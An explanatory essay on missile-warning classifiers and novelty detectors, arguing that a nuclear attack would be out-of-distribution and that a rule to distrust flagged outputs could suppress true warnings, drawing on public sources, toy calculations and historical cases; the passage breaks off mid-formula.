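# Why a real nuclear attack would be out-of-distribution for any warning classifier

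## How missile warning works and what a novelty detector does

Missile warning means detecting missile launches and alerting leaders and armed forces in time to act. In the United States, satellites and radars gather the data, software sorts it, and crews on duty around the clock check the results. A warning classifier is the part of the software that sorts sensor events into categories, such as missile launch, space launch, fire or false track. Older classifiers follow rules that engineers wrote, while newer ones use machine learning to derive rules from examples.

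No state has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so there is no sensor recording of such an attack to train a classifier on. If an attack would look unlike the existing training examples, it would be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Classifiers tend to make more mistakes on such inputs, and engineers can add a second program, a novelty detector, to flag them. But a working detector would also flag a real attack, and a crew ordered to distrust flagged outputs would disregard a true warning. Whether this argument holds depends on how warning systems work and what a novelty detector measures.

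### One launch, from heat to judgement

When a missile leaves its silo, its motor burns hot enough for an infrared satellite to detect it from about 36,000 kilometres away. For more than fifty years, the United States relied on the satellites of the Defense Support Program to detect launches. The first went up in 1970, and the Space Force has now retired the last two, as Albon reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). The program's sensors also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions, so a bright spot alone did not prove that a missile had been launched. A later constellation, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), is still in use, and its successors are on the way. The first of these was complete in January 2026, and in July the congressional auditor GAO said it would launch no earlier than October.

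A single detection is a point of heat at one moment. Software on the ground compares successive images and joins points that could belong to one moving object into a track, the supposed object's path. It estimates speed and heading from the track and assigns the track a type. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how the system automatically classifies the first alerts and passes them upward when the data cross preset thresholds, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, though it notes that much of the detail is secret.

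The track then goes to human crews. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) describes an operations floor at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado where tracks fill the screens, each a potential weapon in flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, the crews work out trajectories and likely impact areas, check whether American or allied forces are at risk, and share the alert within minutes or even seconds.

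A ground radar cannot detect the missile until it has climbed above the radar's horizon, which takes some minutes more. The Upgraded Early Warning Radars, including one at Thule in Greenland, detect intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. According to a 2022 caption on CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury* page, the missile warning crew at Thule had three members, and their unit was part of a network that reports through the Missile Warning Center and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace command.

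The radar step matters because, according to Saltini and colleagues, the American system raises an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. Infrared sensors and radars rely on different physics, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one will seldom cause one in the other. The alert then goes to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where senior officials compare it with other sources and decide how to interpret the launches.

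### Tactical warning, strategic warning and attack assessment

Tactical warning is notice from satellites and radars that missiles are already in flight. Strategic warning is notice, before any launch, that an adversary is preparing to attack. Attack assessment is the judgement of whether the detected launches are an attack and, if so, how large it is and who the target is. When a country tests a missile over the ocean, satellites provide tactical warning, and the assessment is that nobody is under attack. A warning classifier is part of tactical warning, though its output is used in the assessment.

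Official and scholarly usage is looser than this. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found little agreement among American intelligence agencies on how to define warning at all. US Strategic Command, which commands the country's nuclear forces, has defined strategic warning as a notification, probably from intelligence sources and possibly only minutes ahead, "that enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent". Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* quotes this definition and calls it ambiguous, since an "imminent" attack could be one whose missiles are already flying. Saltini and colleagues count launch detection itself as part of strategic warning. The network that carries out most of the steps above has a less ambiguous name, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment.

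### Where machine learning comes in

Apart from software that weeds out false tracks, public documents clearly show machine learning at only one step of this chain, where it sorts the objects that radars follow in mid-flight. The only evidence that it processes satellite data is a contractor's claim. The Pentagon has so far published only a request for machine learning that merges many sources into one picture of the threat.

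Early-warning systems have so far relied mainly on rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024). Because developers set the rules, the software behaves predictably and they can trace an output to its cause. However, they have to add rules for new situations. A machine-learning algorithm instead uses a large set of examples to adjust numerical parameters until they capture the statistical patterns that link inputs to expected outputs. The trained model then applies those parameters to new data.

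The Space Force is changing the software that processes data from its warning satellites. Its new ground system, FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), handles data from both old and new satellites. On 23 September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted its second FORGE delivery for operational use. Space Operations Command said this brought the new data-processing software into the squadron's work. Space Systems Command, which manages the purchase, named SciTec as the software's developer. SciTec (2025) advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said its processing detects stealthier threats sooner and tracks them for longer. Neither command mentioned machine learning in its announcement. SciTec's phrase comes from a press release and could describe either a learned filter that cleans up images or a learned classifier that sorts tracks by type.

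According to Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, FORGE was due by early 2027 to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, whose round-the-clock mission the Space Force treats as one that cannot fail. Sodders also quoted a programme official who described using FORGE to match a hit from an SBIRS satellite with information from a ground radar, which bears directly on the two-sensor rule. FORGE cannot fully replace the older ground system for strategic missile warning until its command-and-control component is ready. The programme's manager expected that in 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025).

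The official evidence is better for the radars. The Missile Defense Agency's *Advanced Object Classification (AOC) 1.1* (3 October 2025), a notice to industry, describes a software upgrade for the Upgraded Early Warning Radars. The software contains 37 algorithms and uses machine learning to improve its overall results against "complex threats with countermeasures". The agency had already fielded version 1.0, which probably uses machine learning too, since the notice attributes it to the product in general. Version 1.1 would add a classification database that the government can reconfigure for new threats without going back to the developer. The classifier works on the midcourse phase, the long coast after the motors have burnt out, when a warhead may travel among decoys and debris. By then there is little doubt that a launch has occurred, and the classifier's task is to tell the objects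 apart.

A broader system exists so far only as a specification. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, invited companies to propose software that would combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports into one current account of space and missile threats. The software, called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, must produce "actionable, confidence-scored alerts" for workflows that range from an analyst handling each alert to full automation. It must also display new data or make it available within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two. DIU's call lists speed and confidence scoring as separate requirements, so the five-second limit applies to displaying data, and there is no explicit deadline for an assessed alert. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile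 threats* (Peck, 2026) places the project in the context of the wars involving Ukraine and Iran, in which crews must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors.

None of these announcements mentions a novelty detector. DIU asks for confidence scores, which measure something else.

### Classifiers, novelty scores and thresholds

A classifier uses measured features, such as speed or brightness, to assign each event to one of a fixed set of classes. In 2021, with support from the Air Force Research Laboratory, Dichter built a small research example, described in *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*. Dichter took second-by-second altitude and speed readings from the public webcasts of 122 rocket launches. The program compares a new launch's curve with every curve on file, stretching or squeezing time so that fast and slow ascents of the same shape still match. It then chooses the class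 from the most similar launches, giving each a vote. In 100,000 trials, each testing a launch that had been removed from the file, the best version used the three most similar launches and gave extra weight to rare classes. It got the rocket family wrong about 12 per cent of the time, and the destination (suborbital, low orbit or beyond) equally often.

A model's training distribution is the range of cases its training data come from and how often each occurs. In Dichter's file, one manufacturer accounts for 100 of the 122 launches, and only nine launches are suborbital. Launches on less common paths had no close match on file, so the program matched them to relatively distant ones, which made errors more likely. It still assigned a class every time because the method cannot return "none of these".

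A confidence score would not reliably reveal that problem, because it usually measures how strongly the evidence favours one class over the others. If the three nearest launches all belong to one class, confidence can be high even when all three are far from the input. A novelty score measures how different the input is from the training data, whatever class the classifier assigns it. A novelty detector computes this score and raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold.

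A toy example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose that the training data consist of launches, with speed measured one minute after first detection. The mean speed is 2.0 kilometres per second with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean) of 0.4, and the mean brightness is 50 units with a standard deviation of 10. For a new event, subtract the mean from each feature and divide by its standard deviation. This gives two numbers, z₁ for speed and z₂ for brightness, and the novelty score is their combined distance from the mean:

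d = √(z₁² + z₂²)

Let the threshold be 3.

| Event | Speed (km/s) | Brightness | z₁ | z₂ | Score d | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launch | 2.4 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | no |
| Launch with a very bright motor | 2.2 | 90 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.0 | yes |
| Fast but dim launch | 2.8 | 30 | 2 | −2 | 2.8 | no |
| Forest fire | 0 | 55 | −5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | yes |

The fire has the highest score but is the least dangerous event in the table. The score measures unfamiliarity, and the training data contained no fires.

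With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer ordinary launches, but an event has to be stranger to be flagged. If the two features are independent and normally distributed, the share of ordinary launches that score above a threshold t is e^(−t²/2). That share is 13.5 per cent at a threshold of 2, 1.1 per cent (about one in ninety) at 3, and about one in three thousand at 4.

The fast but dim launch shows why practical scores are more elaborate. Suppose that faster missiles in the training data are usually brighter, with a correlation ρ of 0.8. An event that is fast and dim then breaks the pattern, although neither value is extreme by itself. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard refinement, takes the correlation into account:

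d = √((z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²))

On this measure, the fast but dim launch scores 6.3 and is flagged, while the ordinary launch falls to 1.1. One detector can therefore flag an event as novel when another does not, and some detectors miss strange inputs.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

An input can be unlike the training data in two ways. Under covariate shift, an event of a known kind looks different from its training examples. For example, when a familiar missile rises under thick cloud, the satellite sees it later than usual, and it looks dimmer. "Missile launch" is still the right label, but the features have moved away from the region where the classifier learned to assign it.

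Semantic shift means the event is of a kind absent from the training data. Russia and China are developing hypersonic glide weapons, which can manoeuvre and have a glide phase. Officials told Sodders that this makes them particularly difficult to track. A classifier whose only classes are ballistic missile, space launch, fire and false track has no correct label for such a weapon.

Whether a nuclear attack would be a covariate or a semantic shift depends on the classes the software uses. If the software classifies individual tracks by type, an attack with familiar missiles adds no new class, so any shift is covariate. If its classes are "attack" and "no attack" and its training data contained no attacks, the shift is semantic.

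### The argument in four premises

The argument about warning classifiers runs as follows.

1. Nobody has trained a warning classifier on a nuclear attack. Sensors have never recorded one, so all the recorded examples come from other events.
2. An attack would differ from the data on which the classifier trained. The difference might lie in the single tracks, or in their number, timing and origin taken together. This goes beyond the first premise, because an event can be missing from the training data and still resemble it.
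3. A working novelty detector flags inputs that differ from the training data.
4. Operators should not trust a flagged output. The evidence for a classifier's accuracy comes from cases like its training data, and a flag means that the present case is not like them.

The conclusion is that operators will distrust the warning when the attack comes.

Suppose satellites detect rising missiles, and the classifier correctly labels the tracks as missile launches. The novelty detector computes a score of 6, above its threshold of 3, and raises a flag. Following the rule, the crew gives the label little weight. A more sensitive detector would not help, because it would only make the flag more certain.

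## The view that an attack must look new, so a working detector flags it

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, the American defence scholars Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) considered software that would warn a government that an enemy was about to strike first. They wrote that there is "zero actual data" on which signs would reliably reveal an imminent preemptive nuclear attack. Analysts who write rules for such software may not know which signs to list, and a machine-learning system has too few examples to learn them from. At best, such a system could report that some behaviour was "outside the norm".

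That report is in effect a novelty flag. Horowitz and his co-authors thought that automated searches for odd behaviour could help intelligence agencies, because software can scan far more data than analysts can. But they doubted that anyone could turn the results into a sound estimate of how likely an attack was. A country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to launch its missiles because it fears being attacked.

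### From strategic to tactical warning

All of this concerns strategic warning, which uses evidence of military preparations to detect a decision that leaders may not have made yet. Tactical warning is easier because a missile that has left its silo is hot and moving, whatever its owner intends, and engineers know which measurements matter. The claim that nobody knows what to look for therefore does not apply to recognizing a single launch.

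The lack of examples does carry over, and it matters most in attack assessment. The available data cover decades without an attack and include no example of one.

More recent authors have applied the point to nuclear command and warning as a whole. In January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI in these systems. In the transcript, *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Scharre asked what the training data for nuclear war would be and answered, "Thankfully, we don't have one." His opponent, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, wanted AI in almost every part of the system except the authority to release weapons. She still agreed that there was a real lack of training data for nuclear use, so sceptics of AI are not the only ones who accept this premise. Breaking Defense's account of the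 debate, *ChatNC3* (2025), noted that the only nuclear weapons ever used in combat were dropped from propeller-driven planes. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also lists the lack of data as one obstacle to trusting AI with nuclear decisions.

Waiting for more data would not help much. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) pointed out that crises and wars are rare and usually unique. Most of the available data therefore come from peacetime competition, and even data from one crisis might be a poor guide to the next.

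### What would differ in the sensor data

The second premise needs separate support. There are six main candidate reasons to think that an attack would look different to satellites, radars and the software that processes their data.

- Many missiles might rise at once. Countries usually test long-range missiles one or a few at a time, while a large attack could put hundreds in the air within minutes. Suppose that the training data average 0.1 launches in any ten minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A period with 100 launches would then lie 333 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector in the earlier toy example raised a flag at 3.
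- The missiles might fly on unusual trajectories. A test missile normally travels from a known site to a known range, often over the sea. An attacking missile could come from a silo or patrol area that has never produced a launch, and it would head for a city or a base.
- The attacker might use weapons or decoys that it had held back from tests. McDonnell and colleagues describe the same problem from the attacker's side: an enemy's wartime defences may match neither its peacetime defences nor the ones that planners expected.
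- Someone might have jammed or blinded the sensors. Tracks would then have gaps, or one sensor would report nothing while another reported a launch. If a headquarters loses contact with several warning sensors, the cause could be a technical fault or an attack, and software trained mostly on faults has little basis for telling them apart.
- Nuclear explosions might already have affected the sensors and networks. A first strike could begin in space, with X-rays and an electromagnetic pulse that disable satellites and equipment on the ground, according to Nuño and Standley, in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* (2018). Later launches would then reach the classifier through damaged equipment.
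- The enemy might choose to look unfamiliar. An attacker who knew that crews disregard flagged outputs would have a reason to trigger the flag, for example by changing how bright a missile appears or by adding odd objects to the scene.

Some of these differences are more certain than others. A large attack would almost certainly stand out by its number of launches, but a single missile would not. The attacker chooses whether to use hidden weapons, jamming or disguise, and might prefer to look as ordinary as possible.

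An attack need not show all six differences to be flagged, because one large difference can be enough. Suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of pushing the novelty score over the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that none does is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7 per cent, so the detector would flag about 95 per cent of attacks. The figure is lower if the differences tend to occur together. For example, the attackers who jam radars may be the same ones who launch hundreds of missiles, and the rest may do nothing unusual.

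### Why a good peacetime record proves little

Engineers usually test a classifier by training it on one part of their data and measuring its accuracy on the rest. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a paper on simulated cyberattacks, explains that if the classifier does well, they assume it will also do well on further samples from the same distribution. The test does not show that it will do well on samples from a different distribution.

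The arithmetic is stark when the classes are "attack" and "no attack". Let p be the share of attacks among the test cases, s the share of harmless events that the classifier gets right, and r the share of attacks that it recognises. Its accuracy is then:

accuracy = (1 − p) × s + p × r

With no attacks in the test data, p is zero, so accuracy equals s and does not depend on r. A program that always answered "no attack" would score 100 per cent.

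If a classifier handles 3,000 independent peacetime events without a false alarm, we can be 95 per cent confident, by a standard statistical rule, that its false-alarm rate is below about one in 1,000. But a peacetime record of any length contains no attacks, so it cannot show whether the classifier would recognise every attack or miss them all.

Scharre compared nuclear warning with other kinds of automation. An autopilot can be proven in peacetime because planes take off and land the same way during a war. Developers of self-driving cars test them on the roads where they will later operate, and the cars have still had fatal accidents. Developers of a nuclear warning system have no real nuclear attacks to test it on. Part of missile warning is closer to the autopilot, since a missile's motor burns in much the same way in a test as in a war, but peacetime launches can't test the judgement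 that many launches amount to an attack.

The correct answer for the same data can also change with the circumstances. McDonnell and colleagues suggested that in peacetime, a decision-support system might learn that a massive cyberattack could warrant a nuclear response. In a major war with thousands already dead, the same cyberattack could be a step towards de-escalation, because the enemy chose it over a physical strike. This example concerns advice to leaders rather than missile tracking, but it shows why familiar-looking inputs offer limited reassurance in a crisis.

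A good record can even make matters worse, because people may stop checking. Researchers call this automation bias. In flight-simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues describe, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid tended to miss problems it did not flag. They also followed the aid when their training suggested that the plane might be at risk. Scharre particularly worried about a system that appears reliable in peacetime, earns its users' trust and then fails in a war.

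### Why a crew might distrust flagged outputs

The third premise, that a working detector flags inputs unlike the training data, is nearly true by definition. Most of the dispute over it is about whether real detectors do this. The fourth premise is a claim about what people should do, and it needs more defence.

The best support for this view comes from the limits of testing, since nobody has measured how often the labels on flagged inputs are correct. Scharre made the point more strongly in the debate, describing AI systems outside their training data as "effectively blind" and saying they could not be trusted in a crisis. This is too sweeping as a judgement on all AI, because the most capable general-purpose models now handle much that is new to them. But a warning classifier is much narrower and may have no class that fits the input.

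A crew could try to check the label another way, but Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, observed that people can recognise bad outputs only if they have some ground truth to test them against. During an attack, the crew would not have that ground truth until the warheads arrived. Lin also thinks that AI is no better equipped than humans to deal with "unknown unknowns", and that humans can at least sometimes guess at them.

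Experience with other weapons is another reason for caution. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Instructing operators to distrust the software in unfamiliar conditions is a natural remedy for that habit.

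The consequences of a false alarm also matter. Some nuclear forces can launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. If the warning is false, a launch would start the war that the system exists to prevent. Disbelieving a true warning is less dangerous for a country with missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike, since it could still retaliate. Horowitz and his co-authors made the general point that the more secure a country's ability to strike back, the less serious the consequences of missing an attack.

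This reasoning suits some countries better than others. According to research by Lora Saalman that they cite, Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, because they fear a disarming strike that their sensors would miss. Such a government would have good reason to reject a rule that discards flagged warnings. The fourth premise is therefore most persuasive for a country with a secure second strike and a strong fear of false alarms, which is roughly how the same authors describe the United States.

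Neither Scharre nor his co-authors proposed the rule in the fourth premise. In the debate, Scharre used the missing data to argue for keeping AI out of nuclear decision-making altogether. The rule becomes a problem only if a military installs the classifier anyway and adds a novelty detector to make it safer.

### How a better detector makes a worse system

Suppose that a classifier recognises 90 per cent of attacks, that a detector flags 95 per cent of them, and that the crew ignores every flagged output. These are invented figures. A correct warning gets through only if the classifier recognises the attack and the detector stays silent. If the two events are independent, the chance is:

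0.90 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045

The crew heeds a correct warning in 4.5 per cent of attacks. With a detector that is much worse at recognising novelty and flags only half of attacks, the figure rises tenfold to 0.90 × 0.50, or 45 per cent.

Independence is a questionable assumption, because the strangest attacks are probably also the hardest to classify, but it makes little difference here. The table gives the result under independence and the lowest and highest figures possible under any relation between the two programs.

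| Attacks flagged | Heeded warnings if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 40% | 50% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 0% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0% | 1% |

A better classifier would hardly help either. Even if it recognised every attack, the detector that flags 95 per cent of the warnings would still leave the crew only 5 per cent to act on.

The calculation assumes the software gives one output for the whole attack. If it flags each track separately, a crew facing 100 missiles would on average see four or five tracks that it was allowed to believe. The crew might doubt even those, because a handful of missiles does not look like a serious attack. In 1983 a Soviet officer doubted a report of five American missiles partly for that reason.

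Other safeguards against false alarms also lower the chance of detection, though usually by much less. If two sensors each independently detect 90 per cent of attacks, a system that needs only one of them to raise the alert detects 99 per cent, and a system that needs both detects 81 per cent. Nuño and Standley describe this effect in the separate network of sensors that detects nuclear explosions, where insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome". Engineers can compensate for it by adding sensors, but they cannot make up for the flag rule's losses by improving the novelty detector, because those losses come from the detector working correctly.

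A military might still adopt the rule because it leaves crews with fewer false alarms. Suppose the classifier produces 20 false reports of an attack over several years and the detector flags 16 of them. Crews who follow the rule have only four to deal with. They notice this benefit every year in peacetime but wouldn't see the harm until an attack came.

The figures depend on crews giving flagged outputs no weight, but a looser practice is possible. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a proposal for AI tools to help analysts anticipate conflicts, would treat its models' outputs as data points for analysts to compare with one another. A crew that treated a flagged warning this way might look at the radar before deciding, which could recover some of the lost 95 per cent.

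### Pearl Harbor and Hiroshima

People discounted surprising warnings long before there were novelty detectors. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American privates in Hawaii were using a radar set mainly for practice when a signal indicated more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away. One of them, Joseph Lockard, later called it the largest group he had ever seen on the screen. He tested the equipment for faults and found none. When he reported the signal, headquarters told him the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers. The aircraft he had detected were part of the Japanese force of 353 planes that attacked Pearl Harbor.

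Nuño and Standley use the episode to argue that people often take their own surprise as evidence that a working alarm system has failed. Lockard's first reaction is a good example, since he looked for a fault because the signal was so large. Headquarters made the decision that mattered, and its reasoning fits the argument less well. It dismissed the report because it already had a harmless explanation, and no rule told anyone to distrust unfamiliar signals.

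The bombing of Hiroshima supports the claim that a new kind of attack can defeat expectations based on earlier attacks, but it counts against the claim that such an attack must look new to the sensors. On 6 August 1945, Japanese radar reportedly picked up only a very small number of aircraft, and the authorities lifted the air-raid alert before the bomb fell. The great raids on Japanese cities had involved large formations of bombers, so a few planes did not look like the start of one. In that sense the first nuclear attack was unlike every earlier attack. But small groups of aircraft were a common sight over Japan, so a novelty detector trained on earlier flights would probably not have flagged them.

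### A computer that calculated the danger of war

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union relied on a computer program to judge the danger of a kind of nuclear attack that nobody had ever seen. The Kremlin assigned the KGB, its main intelligence agency, to develop the program, which was named VRYAN after the Russian acronym for "Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack". Horowitz and colleagues, citing a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, write that it compared Soviet and US strength. Soviet leaders were supposed to use it to determine when they would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive military superiority.

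Soviet leaders already feared that Washington was seeking such superiority, and intelligence officers tended to send in information that agreed with them. The program turned this information into assessments that seemed to confirm the fear, which encouraged more similar reports. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to believe a numerical result. Their anxiety peaked in 1983 during Able Archer 83, a NATO command exercise, when Moscow allegedly put some forces on higher alert because it suspected the exercise was cover for a real strike.

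VRYAN was a tool for strategic warning, and its main fault was biased input, which can also ruin a program that has plenty of past examples. The lack of past attacks made this fault harder to find. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the next day's weather and correct a method that predicts too much rain. The KGB had no attacks to check VRYAN's results against, so it could not establish what level of calculated danger precedes one. Years without an attack did not prove VRYAN wrong either, because a believer could conclude that Soviet readiness had deterred the Americans.

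## The view that an attack is made of launches already seen

Critics of the second premise can point out that a missile's motor burns the same way whatever the missile carries. A nuclear attack would reach the sensors as separate launches, each with a plume and a trajectory, and satellites have recorded thousands of launches. They have never recorded a nuclear raid, meaning all the launches of one attack. The raid's size, timing and purpose would be new, but judging those is the task of attack assessment, not of a classifier that sorts single tracks.

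Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, divided early warning into detection, warning and attack characterization. They noted that there are real data on the signature of a ballistic missile launch but little on the failure of an early-warning system. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, similarly distinguished detecting launches, which AI may be good at, from deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat, which requires an understanding of the political and military context that the software may lack.

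If the critics are right, the flag rule does much less damage. In the earlier toy example, 1.1 per cent of ordinary launches scored above the threshold of 3, so a detector that scored each track separately would flag about two missiles in a raid of 200 familiar ones. A crew that ignored both would still have 198 unflagged tracks, and if the classifier had labelled them correctly, nobody would doubt that something large was under way. The earlier case, in which a crew facing 100 missiles could believe only four or five tracks, assumed that the attack made nearly every track look strange.

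### A filter built on operational records

The best public evidence that a warning classifier can learn from real events is a US Space Force project called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. Sodders (2023) reported in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force crews handle over 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for each real event. Anita McCorvey, who managed the upkeep of the warning satellites' systems, and her team proposed removing many of the false alarms before operators see them. The project won $3 million in an internal competition and had a total budget of $5.4 million.

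The software uses dozens of a track's features, including its motion, speed and altitude, to classify it in real time as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 per cent without discarding any real events. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the reduction applies to tracks from the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit.

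At the published rates, operators would see about 43 false alarms a day instead of about 216. That is still about 240 false alarms for every real event, so people would continue to do much of the sorting.

This software's algorithms draw on operational data logs, according to Sodders, and C4ISRNET reported in January 2024 that the developer, Northrop Grumman, trained it on real-world data, so its training was not limited to tests, exercises and simulations. By then the satellites had been observing the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Neither the company nor the Space Force has published a list of the launches in the training set.

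It is unclear whether the software entered service. The Space Force planned to accept it for operational use by the end of March 2025. In November 2026, Agahi still described it only as something Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024, and neither the company nor the Space Force appears to have announced its acceptance. Meanwhile, Space Operations Command began using FORGE's data processing, and the Space Force may have moved the filter to FORGE, replaced it or dropped it.

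### What zero losses can prove

The value of finding that a filter discards no real events depends on how many real events the study contained. Sodders gave only the total number of tracks. If the study had the usual mix of one real event for every 1,200 false alarms, the 100,000 tracks included about 83 real events.

Let q be the share of real events that the filter loses in the long run. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing none of 83 is:

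(1 − q)⁸³

This chance falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/83, or 3.6 per cent (3.5 per cent without the approximation). Zero losses in 83 events therefore rule out loss rates above about 3.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but not lower ones. The filter could still discard as many as one real missile in 28.

The actual mix is unpublished, and it matters a great deal. Engineers often add examples of a rare class to help a model learn it, so the study may well have included far more than 83 real events.

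| Share of real events among 100,000 tracks | Real events | Highest loss rate compatible with zero losses (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,201 | 83 | 3.6% |
| 3 in 100 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 0.006% |

The middle row is close to an older official estimate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an Air Force colonel said in 2016 that the warning satellites picked up more than 300 missile events and more than 10,000 "events of interest" in a normal year. The figures behind the false-track project imply only about 65 real events a year. Whiting (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, told the Senate that American sensors had tracked over 6,000 missile launches in 2025. Recent wars must explain part of the increase, but a fall from 300 to 65 and a rise to 6,000 are hard to explain unless the officials were counting different things.

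Even the worst loss rate in the table, 3.6 per cent, is tolerable for a large raid if losses are independent. A filter with that rate would drop about seven of 200 missiles, and the remaining 193 would still be evidence of a large raid. It would drop all five missiles in a five-missile attack about once in 16 million such attacks.

The weak point of this reassurance is its assumption that the filter misses each missile independently. If the filter discards one missile because of its type, it will probably discard the other four as well. The bound also doesn't apply to a weapon that was absent from the study, however many real events the study contained.

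### Weapons missing from the training set

John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, which makes the software, told C4ISRNET that the software relies on "profiles", proven characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude. When a country changes a weapon or develops a new one, he said, the company has to add it to the training scenarios "so that the system knows about it". His account implies that a weapon that hasn't been added could be a problem.

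The severity of the problem depends on what the filter learned. A filter that learned what real missiles look like and discarded everything else would discard a sufficiently new missile along with the false tracks. If the filter instead learned what false tracks look like, such as sunlight reflected off clouds, and discarded only close matches, a new missile would usually get through because it would not resemble a reflection. Stengel's account of profiles fits the first design better. However, the study's filter reduced false tracks by 80 per cent and let the other fifth through, so it does not discard everything that fails to match a missile perfectly.

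Stengel also said that, as a safeguard, the software still shows the operator tracks that don't seem like real missiles, and the operator decides. It can't show every track the filter classifies as false, or operators would have as many to check as before, so it presumably shows only the doubtful ones. The operator would then not see a new weapon's track if the software wrongly rejected it with high confidence.

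Several weapons now in development could test these safeguards. North Korea has flown the Hwasong-16, an intermediate-range missile with a hypersonic glide vehicle, and China unveiled the DF-61, an intercontinental missile, in September 2025, according to Whiting. A glide vehicle starts its flight on a rocket, so its first minutes should look fairly similar to past launches in infrared satellite data. Its flight departs from that pattern after it separates from the rocket and begins to manoeuvre.

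China is also working on a fractional orbital bombardment system, which sends a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circle. Whiting warned that such a weapon could approach from any direction to evade early-warning radars. Its ascent may also look like a satellite launch, so a classifier could label it "space launch" with high confidence, which would describe the trajectory correctly but miss the danger.

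One counterargument is that an attacker who wants a weapon to work has to test it, and tests give other countries' satellites the data they need to update their software. A missile that has only been shown in a parade has left no infrared record, but its owner also has little reason to trust it. For newer or less tested missiles, Hruby and Miller suggested adding simulated launches based on the physics of rocket combustion. The risk is therefore greatest between a weapon's first flights and the software update that includes it, and for small attacks. A large attack would almost certainly include older missiles, whose tracks would raise the alarm even if the filter dropped those of every new missile.

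### Missiles fired in war

Satellites have recorded missiles in combat since at least 1991, when the Defense Support Program detected Iraqi Scuds during the Gulf War. In November 2024, Russia fired a rarer type, an intermediate-range missile called the Oreshnik that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The large raids have come from Iran.

In January 2020 Iran launched more than a dozen ballistic missiles at American forces at Al Asad Air Base in Iraq. On 13 April 2024 it fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with some 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Even Better'* reports that on 1 October Iran fired another 200 missiles from several locations, almost all of them ballistic. Whiting said Iran fired over 500 ballistic missiles "in mass salvos" during the twelve-day war of June 2025.

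The war that began on 28 February 2026 added more launches to the record. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* counted more than 500 ballistic missiles by the fourth day, after which launches fell steeply. Iran fired 650 medium-range missiles at Israel over about ten weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026). It also fired two missiles at the British and American base on Diego Garcia, 3,800 kilometres away, probably using modified satellite launchers, but neither reached the base. In April the head of US Space Command said that American space systems were detecting Iran's launches quickly, according to *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026).

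These launches are real attacks, with real attempts to overwhelm a defence, and no exercise could offer quite the same data. They differ from an intercontinental attack in distance, though, and distance determines speed. On the most economical path, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, a missile that has to travel a distance D over the ground needs a speed at burnout (when its motors stop) of roughly:

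v = 7.9 km/s × √(2s / (1 + s)), where s = sin(D / 2R)

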